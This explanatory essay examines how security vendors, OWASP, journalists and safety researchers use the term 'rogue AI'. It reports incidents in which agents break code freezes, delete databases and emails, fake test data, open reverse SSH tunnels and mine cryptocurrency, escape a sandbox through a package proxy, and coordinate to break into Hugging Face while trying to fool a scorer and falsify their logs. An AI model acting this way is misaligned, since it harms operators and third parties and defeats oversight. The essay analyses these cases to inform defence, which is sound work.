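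Trend Micro also reports the findings of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Apollo believed that an early version of o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims. It did not believe the model could cause a catastrophe by scheming, though it called this a subjective judgement. Trend Micro concludes that "cognition and deception can cause accidental Rogue AI".

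Calling a scheming AI an accident is consistent, though it sounds odd, because "accidental" describes the intentions of the people involved, and nobody at the company wanted the AI to scheme. But this puts Bengio's main fear in the same category as a configuration mistake, and the table gives advice only for the mistake. In the o1 case, following that advice would reveal the open route to Docker but not the model's readiness to use it.

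Trend Micro's use of "misalignment" makes it harder to distinguish an attack from an alignment failure. In its September post, the company says the best way to measure alignment is to watch what an AI does and ask whether it is breaking its rules or acting dangerously. A hijacked assistant and one that has found a bad shortcut would both fail this test, so the result doesn't show which problem occurred. By October, Trend Micro was using "misalignment" for an AI that "has been compromised or is behaving in an unintended manner", which covers cases with and without an attacker.

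The same October post quotes the definition in MIT's AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 700 AI risks, as if it described the same thing. MIT's definition is much closer to the safety researchers' idea. It covers AI that acts against human goals or values, perhaps because of reward hacking, and that may use deception to seek power or spread copies of itself. It does not mention prompt injection or stolen access.

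The company is more careful about blame. It writes that AI agents "are not responsible for going rogue; we can't blame the math", and that every agent should have a specific person accountable for it. This is good advice for an organisation, but deciding who is accountable for the damage doesn't explain why the agent caused it.

### Kranz's objection

Tom Kranz rejected the whole classification in *What Trend Micro gets wrong about Rogue AI*, a reply to the post of 3 October. "Rogue AI doesn't exist," he wrote. He argued that there are only dual-use tools, which people can use for attack or defence. Security staff have worked with such tools for decades. For example, a scanner that finds weak points in a network is equally useful to the company that owns the network and to somebody who wants to break in.

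This works well for the malicious type, because a defender learns no more from calling a criminal's language model "rogue" than from calling it "malware." It works less well for the subverted type, because persuasive text in a file can turn an AI agent, unlike a scanner, against its operator. Agents have no firm separation between the material they read and the instructions they follow.

The objection fails for the accidental type. "Dual use" describes two groups of people with opposite aims. When the salary chatbot misbehaved in answering a question about career development, there was no attacker or defender, because the employee wanted advice and the company wanted to provide it.

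Kranz's second argument is stronger. He says that AI is "just software", and that organisations already know how to assess software risks but mostly do it badly. An ordinary assessment of the chatbot would have included checking which files it could read, and would have found the salaries. Such an assessment would also have caught the problem with the token at PocketOS. Kranz's argument is enough to explain many of the incidents that people call rogue AI.

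The o1 test is harder to fit in. A careful engineer might have noticed that the test machine exposed its controls, but would have been much less likely to predict what the model did with them, because ordinary software reports an error and stops when it runs into a broken program. Kranz describes AI systems as "authoritative statistics engines" that are only as good as their data. That description already fit o1 poorly, and it fits the agents that companies use now even less. Kranz's basic precautions would still limit the damage, but they don't require anyone to consider what an agent might try when the obvious method fails.

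### OWASP's tenth category

In its October post, Trend Micro complained that the best-known list of security risks for language models had no entry for misalignment. The list came from OWASP, a non-profit organisation whose rankings of software flaws many security teams use as checklists. OWASP (2025) published a separate top ten for AI agents on 9 December 2025, and says it developed the list with more than 100 experts and practitioners. Most of the ten categories describe a weak point or a method of attack. ASI01, for example, is "Agent Goal Hijack", in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve. The last category, ASI10, is "Rogue Agents".

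Chris Hughes, who sat on the list's expert review board, quotes the formal definition in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Rogue agents are "malicious or compromised AI agents" that depart from their intended function or authorised scope and act "harmfully, deceptively, or parasitically" among people or other agents. "Compromised" is clear enough, but "malicious" could mean an agent that a criminal built or one that has turned against the people who run it. Neither word clearly fits an agent that simply takes a harmful shortcut.

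Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who led the project, described the category differently on the day they released it. Their *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* summarises ASI10 as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is the "Replit meltdown" of July 2025, in which a coding agent that nobody had attacked deleted a live database after repeatedly ignoring an instruction not to change any code.

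Both versions appear in one set of slides from the following month, *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026). The overview defines rogue agents as "compromised or malicious". The ASI10 slide says that an agent becomes "misaligned or compromised", and lists repeated prompt injections, gradual drift and compromised components as possible causes. It again uses Replit as the example, and says the agent hallucinated a maintenance task and then carried it out. By this account, OWASP's standard example of rogue AI began with the kind of error that Trend Micro had excluded from the term. Sotiropoulos tries to limit the drama, describing deceptive behaviour by agents on another slide as "not a Terminator Movie".

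A longer guide from the same group, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), came out in the same month as the top ten and separates the two meanings better, at least at first. It lists 17 threats, with separate entries for misalignment and rogue agents. Threat 7, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", covers agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input". Threat 13, "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems", covers malicious or compromised agents, such as one that impersonates a company's payment-approval agent and lets fraudulent transactions through. A security team using this guide would reserve "rogue" for cases involving an attacker.

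The guide blurs this separation in a later passage, which says that misaligned behaviour occurs when attackers exploit prompt injection or an AI's own tendency to get around constraints. The category was supposed to cover cases without an attacker. The Replit deletion appears under neither heading. OWASP lists it under supply chain attacks, alongside a case in which an intruder planted a destructive instruction in Amazon's coding assistant. No intruder was involved at Replit, and the guide itself attributes the deletion to poor separation between test and live systems, among other things. In one month, the same project presented the incident as both a rogue agent and a supply chain attack.

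The guide's examples of misaligned behaviour also include an AI drone that reportedly treated its operator's order to abort as an obstacle "in a military simulation", with lethal results. This looks like Colonel Hamilton's story, which he had withdrawn two and a half years earlier. OWASP's "reportedly" gives little warning to readers using the guide to decide which dangers are real.

### Two readings of ASI10

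Companies that explain ASI10 to their customers have taken it in both directions. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a free lesson from a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, repeats the definition with "malicious or compromised" in it. The lesson follows a fictional agent called Indexer, which reads documents in approved folders and keeps a company's search index up to date. Its decline has several steps:

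1. Indexer reads a poisoned document that looks like an internal memo. The memo suggests that broad coverage is good and that documents people rarely open are of little value.
2. Indexer takes this as guidance about its own job. It begins to follow links out of the approved folders, which its permissions happen to allow.
3. Other agents come to rely on the larger index. One of them, a compliance agent, uses it to certify data coverage.
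4. Indexer marks security warnings as unimportant, because hardly anyone opens them, and they drop out of the search results.
5. A compliance review misses a known flaw. Investigators find no malicious code and no broken rule.

The scenario illustrates why permissions are not enough, since Indexer never did anything the system forbade. Snyk says companies normally check whether an agent is allowed to do something, and should also check whether it is still doing the job they gave it.

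The lesson's real-life comparison, however, is a misconfigured deployment that involved no AI agent and nothing compromised in the sense of the definition. In 2012, an automated trading system at Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because a mistake during an update had left old code running on one server. Snyk itself notes that there was no external attacker.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* lists scheming and reward hacking among the common patterns. In one of its scenarios, which involves no attacker, an agent told to minimise costs deletes the company's backups because that saves the most money. Like the boat in OpenAI's racing game, the agent does well on the measure it was given without doing what its owner wanted.

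Zealynx, which audits software for cryptocurrency businesses, goes furthest in *OWASP ASI10 Explained*, calling ASI10 the threat that remains "even when no attacker is actively steering the agent". One of its examples is a customer-service agent that managers judge by the number of tickets it resolves, and that closes tickets after giving partial answers. Another is an agent that gradually expands its own role from drafting messages to sending them. Zealynx says a rogue agent need not be malicious and attributes that view to OWASP, although "malicious" is the first word of OWASP's definition. In the trade press, TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes both meanings with the phrase "compromised or misaligned agents".

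Snyk and PointGuard AI agree that ASI10 concerns the loss of "behavioral integrity" after an agent has begun to diverge from its purpose, and that the cause of the divergence is a separate matter. Their readings can coexist because ASI10 is defined by its symptom, as "fever" is. Each company will fill in the cause it has been thinking about, whether that is an intruder or a badly chosen target. Two firms could therefore report ASI10 incidents that have nothing in common except that an agent had stopped doing its job.

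### Obedient agents, ordinary bugs and unapproved tools

Other vendors used "rogue" without following either reading. Palo Alto Networks' *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue* (2025), published a month before OWASP's list, says that agents go rogue "because we give them too much freedom". Tired administrators approve one access request after another, and an agent that started with narrow permissions gradually collects broad ones. The company writes that "AI agents are not malicious, but they are obedient", although "rogue" usually implies disobedience. Its description fits prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions from the wrong person, but not the Replit agent, which disobeyed an instruction to leave the code alone.

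Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a register of incidents kept by a company that sells access-control software, is broader still. It lists Replit's deletion, a group of agents that attackers had tricked, and a bug in the connection that Asana, a maker of project-management software, provides for AI tools. The bug could have let customers see other customers' projects, though nobody confirmed that anyone had exploited it. Asana fixed the code and told the affected customers. The register includes this incident even though the fault was in ordinary software that serves AI, and no agent exceeded its instructions or followed anyone else's.

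The business press also used the term loosely. Entrepreneur's *Your AI Agents Can Go Rogue Without You Knowing* applies "rogue AI" to systems that depart from their established behaviour or produce unpredictable results. It distinguishes AI safety, which deals with flaws in a model's design, from AI security, which deals with outside attackers, but it treats both the flaws and the attackers as sources of rogue AI.

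"Rogue AI" could also mean a chatbot that staff use for work without the company's approval, by analogy with a rogue access point, a wireless router that an employee plugs in without asking. Security companies usually call this "shadow AI", and Trend Micro keeps the terms apart. Its October 2024 post notes that OWASP had called shadow AI the "most pressing non-adversary LLM threat" for many organisations, and adds that "rogues thrive in shadow". A rogue AI might go unnoticed among unapproved tools because a company can't monitor an AI it doesn't know about. OWASP's guide uses both words in a scenario called "Shadow Agent Deployment", but there an attacker creates the hidden agent, using the company's own credentials.

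Unapproved use of an AI system is different from misbehavior by the system itself. An employee who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot may have broken a rule and exposed a secret, even though the chatbot did only what it was asked.

### What the companies sell and what defenders need

Kranz writes that Trend Micro is interested in rogue AI because it wants to sell security tools, and that it is dangerous to let the people who sell protection decide what counts as a threat. Executives then buy products out of fear of something new when they should be assessing their risks.

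The posts give some support for this. In August 2024 Trend Micro described itself as "early to market" with a view of the problem. Palo Alto Networks ends its advice by recommending a product that discovers agents and restricts their permissions. PointGuard AI follows its list of rogue behaviours with an offer of kill switches that work "in milliseconds", and Zealynx interrupts its article to advertise a $500 membership. Each company's diagnosis also tends to match what it sells. Palo Alto Networks sells control over permissions and names excess permissions as one of the biggest causes. Zealynx sells audits of how agents behave when no one is attacking them, and says ASI10 is really about that behaviour.

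That is a reason to doubt the vendors' claims about how common or urgent the danger is and which cause matters most, but their individual diagnoses can still be right. The PocketOS deletion involved the kind of over-powerful credential that Palo Alto Networks had warned about in its post five months earlier.

The wish to sell products doesn't fully explain the broad category either. OWASP gives its guides away, yet its category was about as broad as Trend Micro's. The review board for its agent list included people from companies with products to sell (Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Cisco), but also people from the US standards agency NIST and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

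A plainer reason is that a company's defenders have to deal with every cause. If an agent is deleting customer records, the person on duty has to stop it, whether the cause is a criminal's instructions, a bad setting or the agent's own mistake. Trend Micro says unusual activity on a network can be an early sign of rogue AI "no matter how it was caused". A safety researcher studying why models scheme can leave stolen passwords to somebody else, but a security department has to handle both problems.

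The broad category of "rogue AI" is therefore most useful in the first few minutes of an incident. Snyk advises companies to cut off a suspect agent immediately and preserve its memory, its recent actions and the text it was working from. Snyk warns that without this record, investigators cannot tell whether the agent drifted, somebody compromised it or its designers made a mistake, and each cause requires a different response.

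## 2025 to mid-2026: workplace accidents with AI agents are called rogue

On 18 July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, wrote on X that "@Replit goes rogue during a code freeze" (reproduced in SFist, 2025). Replit's agent, which builds software from requests in ordinary language, had just deleted the database behind an app he was making. Lemkin used "rogue" for a product that had failed a customer, and over the following year journalists used the word in much the same way for similar accidents. People who had never heard of Bengio's definition or OWASP's list probably first encountered the phrase in these stories.

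### Replit's code freeze

Lemkin had spent more than a hundred hours over nine days getting the agent to build an app around a database of business contacts. By SaaStr's count, the database held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. The agent could change the live records because Replit's apps used one database for both testing and real customers, which Lemkin had not realised. He told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing, but it deleted the records. When he asked why, it replied that it had "panicked" after its queries came back empty. It also told him that nobody could recover the data, but Replit's rollback feature worked, and by the next day Lemkin was using the service again.

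TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* described "a rogue Replit coding agent" that, according to one user, had lied. The Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quoted a passage from another article that said the agent had "gone full HAL 9000", but that this was not a catastrophic software failure.

The agent probably did not lie about the recovery. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have been mistaken. Lemkin could have checked, since The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already said that rollback covered databases. He told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's answer. His other complaint, that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and false test reports, is harder to explain by a lack of documentation.

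The broken freeze is better evidence of misalignment. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters against changing the code. They may not all have come before the deletion, because The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes the same number just after mentioning a different offence, the creation of 4,000 fictional people. But on 20 July Lemkin wrote that the agent had broken another freeze, seconds after he posted that there was no way to enforce one in Replit. A freeze was only a request to the model.

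Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones and was working on a mode that let the agent discuss plans without changing anything. The separation alone would have saved Lemkin's records. The deletion therefore had two causes, misalignment and a misconfigured deployment, although the bad setting was Replit's default rather than a customer's mistake. OWASP mentioned only misalignment when it used the deletion as its example of a rogue agent.

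### Amazon says it was the user

Amazon accepted only the second kind of cause when one of its own agents took down a live system. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let a coding agent called Kiro deal with a problem in the system that shows customers their spending. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected parts of mainland China. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, who had not needed the second person's approval that AWS normally requires.

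Amazon published a correction that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a person typing commands, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The headline of The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) attributed the mistake to the agent. According to GeekWire, many other outlets also cited the story as an example of the risks of such tools.

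Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times called Kiro rogue. A trade column, *AI doesn't think like a human* (2026), came closest. It concluded from the incident that companies should run agents from accounts with minimal access, to limit the damage an agent can do "if/when it goes rogue". The word doesn't fit well here, because Kiro may have had permission. The column reports that AWS declined to say what Kiro had asked the engineer, or what the engineer had said "when approving the request". If the engineer knowingly approved a deletion, Kiro did what it was permitted to do, but if the approval was vaguer, Kiro's choice of method helps explain the incident.

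The evidence supports a misconfigured deployment but leaves open whether Kiro was also misaligned. Amazon's comparison with other tools is only partly fair. A person with those permissions could have deleted the environment, but an ordinary script deletes only what it was written to delete, and nobody appears to have told Kiro to solve the problem that way. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a reason to blame the user rather than the agent. Its main remedy, a second reviewer, makes sense in either case because the reviewer can catch a bad plan from a person or an agent.

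### An alignment director's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. It deleted more than 200 emails. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect. "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote, referring to the computer where the agent was working. The incident made her, in the words of Fortune (2026), "the most talked about person at Meta" for a day.

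The word "rogue" appears in the titles of Çıtak (2026), *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, and an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). According to the monitor's machine-written summary, the agent "ignored her commands". Yue herself called the incident a "rookie mistake" and added that alignment researchers "aren't immune to misalignment". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent running out of room for text replaces earlier parts of its session with a shorter version. The shorter version left out her instruction to wait.

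The agent no longer had the instruction to wait, so its failure to wait was closer to a memory fault than to disobedience. But losing that instruction doesn't explain why it started deleting things when Yue had only asked for suggestions. One reader guessed that it had other standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied, in a post quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that she had already removed all of those she could find. She added, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet."

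Compaction doesn't explain the failed stop messages either, because they were new. Other readers noted that she had written to the agent in plain English when a command such as "/stop" might have worked. It isn't clear from her posts why the agent didn't stop. Her messages may never have interrupted the task already running, which would be a fault in the software around the model, or the model may have received them and carried on, which would be much more worrying.

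The deletion was misalignment in the sense that the agent acted in a way its user had ruled out, with no attacker involved. The agent's access also contributed. An agent that only makes suggestions needs to read email, not delete it, and under least privilege, losing the instruction would have been harmless. Joshua Woodruff, who runs the consultancy MassiveScale.AI, told the trade column that people write an instruction and "assume it's a control", when it is only a suggestion that the model can forget.

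### ROME and the cryptocurrency

Two weeks later the press reported an incident that sounded much more like the rogue AI of the safety literature. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that an AI agent "went rogue and started a side hustle mining cryptocurrencies." The agent was ROME, a coding model that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had been training.

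The story came from a few paragraphs in a long technical paper, *Let It Flow* (2025). Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the researchers' training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred across separate training runs. They compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records and found that the traffic matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

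In the most striking episode, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to a computer outside Alibaba. Because the machine inside the network starts this kind of connection, a firewall that blocks only incoming connections will not stop it, and the outside computer can then send commands back in. The agent had also mined cryptocurrency on graphics chips meant for training. The paper mentions higher costs and legal exposure but gives no figures. It says that none of the agent's tasks called for mining or tunnelling, and describes the behaviour as an "instrumental side effect" of training an agent to use tools.

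If that is right, ROME is a case of misalignment, helped by a sandbox (a closed test environment) that failed to contain the agent. But the paper doesn't say what the agent was working on or reproduce the logs. In *sfv's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter proposed that the agent had installed a malicious software package. The commenter argued that a tunnel into Alibaba's cloud is of almost no use to an agent already there, but very useful to an outside attacker who wants to look around. This would make ROME a compromised agent, or at least the carrier of somebody else's attack. The explanation fits the paper's description of the logs, because the agent would have started the installation itself, and the package could then have caused the strange traffic. The researchers conclude instead that an agent can produce such behaviour spontaneously during training, but they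 don't consider a malicious package in their account of the incident.

It is unclear whether the agent was ROME. The paper describes the incident in its section on preparing training data, and the researchers used several other models to generate that data. But the same passage attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which suggests the agent was ROME.

The team later wrote on X that a model doing a security audit had to investigate unusually heavy processor use on a server, and that it simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. The team said that everything had stayed inside an isolated sandbox, but the paper had described behaviour "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox" and a connection to an external address. Both accounts could be true only if they describe different episodes. The cause of the ROME incident is best recorded as unknown, although the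 researchers themselves attributed it to misalignment.

### PocketOS and its headlines

Two news outlets used the word "rogue" for the PocketOS deletion in April 2026, but Jer Crane's long post about it did not. "This isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API," Crane wrote. He blamed a whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making those connections safe. Tom's Hardware quoted his phrase "systemic failures" in an article whose web address ends with "goes rogue". The television station 6abc put the word in quotation marks in its headline, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

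Crane asked for five changes. Four would apply to any software: limits on what each token can do, backups stored elsewhere, published recovery times, and, before anything is destroyed, a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. The fifth concerned the instructions that AI companies give their models. He wrote that these are "advisory, not enforcing", so the rules that matter have to be built into the systems the agent connects to.

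Railway, the hosting company, already had one such rule, but only for people. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, whereas the older route that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab says that Railway has since added the same delay to the older route. According to Railway's post, an agent works from its own interpretation of a task, which can drift, and this one treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else.

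That description matches misalignment as closely as evidence from outside the model can. The token points to a misconfigured deployment, for which Railway has accepted some responsibility. The case for misalignment is weaker if the agent really mistook the volume for a test copy, as it told Crane afterwards, because it would then have misunderstood the system rather than disregarded its owner's interests. The Verge advised taking such details "with a grain of salt" in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*.

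### From a deleted inbox to superintelligence

After his weekend with Replit, Lemkin said that he was "a little worried about safety now". In March 2026, the safety researcher Krueger used similar incidents to argue for a global shutdown of advanced AI development. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) starts with the agent that deleted Yue's emails, the mining agent and the agent that published an attack on a software engineer. Krueger trained under Bengio and founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. The phrase was therefore broadening within AI safety too. Bengio's 2023 definition would not have covered an agent that deletes emails, but Krueger uses "rogue AI" both for that agent and for a superintelligence that could kill people.

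Few people worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a philosopher in 2023 that it could blackmail and ruin him, because it could only produce text. Krueger argues that agents are more dangerous because they can do anything a person could do on a computer. In Krueger's account, developers cannot give agents unbreakable rules because they grow these systems through something like trial and error and do not understand the result. Tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, yet the systems become more capable every year and competition pushes companies to release them. Krueger concludes that the small incidents are early signs of a failure of control that will eventually be catastrophic.

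His claim that "three in three weeks is a pattern" is the weakest part of his argument. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* notes that the ROME paper first appeared in December 2025, so only the news coverage was from "last week". Three reports are also weak evidence without some idea of how many agents were in use, because the same failure rate produces more incidents when more people use agents.

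If nobody can make a model follow instructions reliably, the damage from a lapse depends on what the agent can access. Fortune (2026) makes a similar point about Amazon, where one bad change can affect millions of customers. The limited damage so far is therefore not very reassuring. PocketOS recovered its data because Railway kept off-site copies, which did not depend on the agent's behavior.

The five cases support the argument to different degrees. An agent acting against a clear instruction is evidence that instructions don't control it, but if an agent does damage using permissions it should never have had, the cause may only be careless administration.

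| Case | Did the agent act against a clear instruction? | Would narrower access have prevented the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, a code freeze, which it broke more than once | Yes, with a separate test database |
| Amazon | Unknown, and the engineer may have approved the plan | Yes, or a second person's approval might have |
| Yue | Yes, but it had lost the first instruction, and may not have received the later ones | Yes, with permission to read email but not delete it |
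| ROME | No instruction reported, though the sandbox was meant to contain it | Partly, since blocking outgoing connections would have stopped the tunnel |
| PocketOS | Not exactly, since the written rule covered only git commands | Yes, with a token that worked only for web domains |

The Replit incident is the strongest evidence for Krueger's view, because the agent broke an explicit prohibition, then broke it again when people were already watching. The Amazon outage is the weakest, because it is not evidence about whether people can control AI if the engineer approved the plan.

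Even the Replit case falls well short of a takeover. The agent did not hide from Lemkin, copy itself elsewhere or try to stop him from restoring the data. Yue's agent stopped once she reached her computer. Several of these failures also look like incompetence, and better models may have fewer of them. A more capable agent would be more likely to remember an instruction and to check whether a volume holds live data before deleting it. Krueger and other safety researchers most fear a system that understands its instructions and works around them. The number of accidents does not show whether that danger is near or gone.

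An agent's apparent defiance can also stem from a bug in ordinary software. Crane mentions a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed the failure to a "critical bug" in the feature that was supposed to restrict the agent to planning. The model still failed to follow the instruction, but a working restriction would have blocked the commands.

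ROME would be much stronger evidence if the paper showed that the agent was mining cryptocurrency to achieve something. It does not, and a malicious package would explain the same traffic without the agent having any goal. Theorists did predict that powerful AI systems would take computing power nobody offered them and open ways out of their test environments. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) links the case to "convergent instrumental goals", the intermediate aims, such as gaining resources, that would help with almost any final goal. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is far better documented.

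Krueger and the operators also draw opposite practical conclusions. He wants governments to control or eliminate the advanced chips that AI depends on, and suggests prosecuting companies that build systems which could go rogue and kill people. Replit separated its databases, Amazon added a reviewer and Railway delayed its deletions. These repairs are cheap and would have prevented most of the damage, so it is fair to doubt that a deleted inbox calls for a global shutdown. But they work only if an agent stops at a barrier. At PocketOS, Railway's 48-hour delay already protected the volume from anyone using the website, but the agent happened to find a token that worked on the older route and bypassed the delay, with no sign that it was trying to.

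## July to September 2026: one break-in is called a security incident, then misalignment

Unlike the PocketOS agent, a group of agents at OpenAI got past their controls on purpose. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, they spent days looking for ways out and eventually broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI first called this a security incident, and five weeks later also called it misalignment. Many journalists called the break-in "rogue" throughout.

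### From the test to the break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. A typical task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves it got in. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. To see the most they could do, it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and with a reduced tendency to refuse.

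OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. There was one indirect route out. Agents often need to install ordinary software, so they could request it from Artifactory, an internal service that downloaded packages on their behalf. Agents had been misusing this service for two months before the break-in, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

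- 12 May: During training, an agent that needs a missing file leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents add notes of their own, and the service turns into a message board.
- 26 May: Agents use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team notices some of this activity.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff trace it to an ExploitGym run. They advise that nobody needs to stop the run.
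- 4 July: The agents' heavy use of Artifactory makes it crash. The security team repairs it, which also wipes the message board, and testing resumes on 7 July.
- 8 July: Agents set up a new message board and find another way onto the internet.
- 10 July: An agent finds 14 Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public web and posts them on the board.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, gain administrator-level control of parts of its systems, and copy four private code repositories and some internal data.

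Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

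Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on 19 July, and on 20 July the two companies discovered that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July.

### What the agents were looking for

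In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found a different main motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But the benchmark's published paper led them to expect that an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained without exploiting the assigned weakness.

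Many of the agents couldn't pass such a check honestly because their tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. So the agents tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They searched Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs that might contain clues.

OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the second check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first day, and the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

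This was still reward hacking, but the difference in motive affects how to prevent it. Hiding the answer keys better would not have stopped these agents, because they already had the answers. A company that relied on OpenAI's July account might conclude that it should do exactly that.

The evidence comes mostly from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's "confession", because the agents wrote it while they were working rather than afterwards for an angry customer. The reasoning also matches the agents' actions. But the investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on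 "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

In the transcripts, agents repeatedly wrote that the attack was outside their task. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which reported in late July that "the AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that noted it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and called this "arguably unauthorized". Another agent stopped because its instructions did not cover harm to real systems. A different agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

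Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help other agents cheat. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. This behavior is hard to describe as single-minded pursuit of the assigned goal.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions, and some learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of their transcripts, all in small tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received.

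### From "intrusion" to "misalignment"

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an "intrusion" by an "attacker" that was using an autonomous agent system. Hugging Face used an AI model of its own to analyse more than 17,000 events from the attacker's log. It treated the break-in as malicious use, assuming that somebody was running the agents on purpose, either with a commercial model stripped of its safeguards or with one that anybody can download, and it reported the attack to the police. That was a sensible assumption, since the traffic would have looked much the same if criminals had sent it. One reader commented under the post that the break-in was "literally the plot of terminator 2". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) followed Hugging Face's account and called the break-in a shift from "AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations".

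The following week OpenAI said that its own models, not a criminal, had carried out the break-in. Its statement, published under the heading "Security", called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". It mentioned alignment only in the last of five planned responses, alongside cyber protections and monitoring. OpenAI did not use the word "rogue", but a headline in Infosecurity Magazine the next day was "Open AI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company". Other outlets described the event without using the word. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes CNBC, which wrote that the models "broke out", and ABC7, which wrote that OpenAI's technology "acted on its own". The programmer Simon Willison called the event an "accidental cyberattack" (Willison, 2026), which conveys both the harm and the lack of human intent.

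Outsiders were quicker than OpenAI to call the break-in an alignment problem. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before OpenAI released the models' reasoning, called it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in ways its creators did not intend. Fortune (2026) reported on 22 July that experts said this was far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers worry about.

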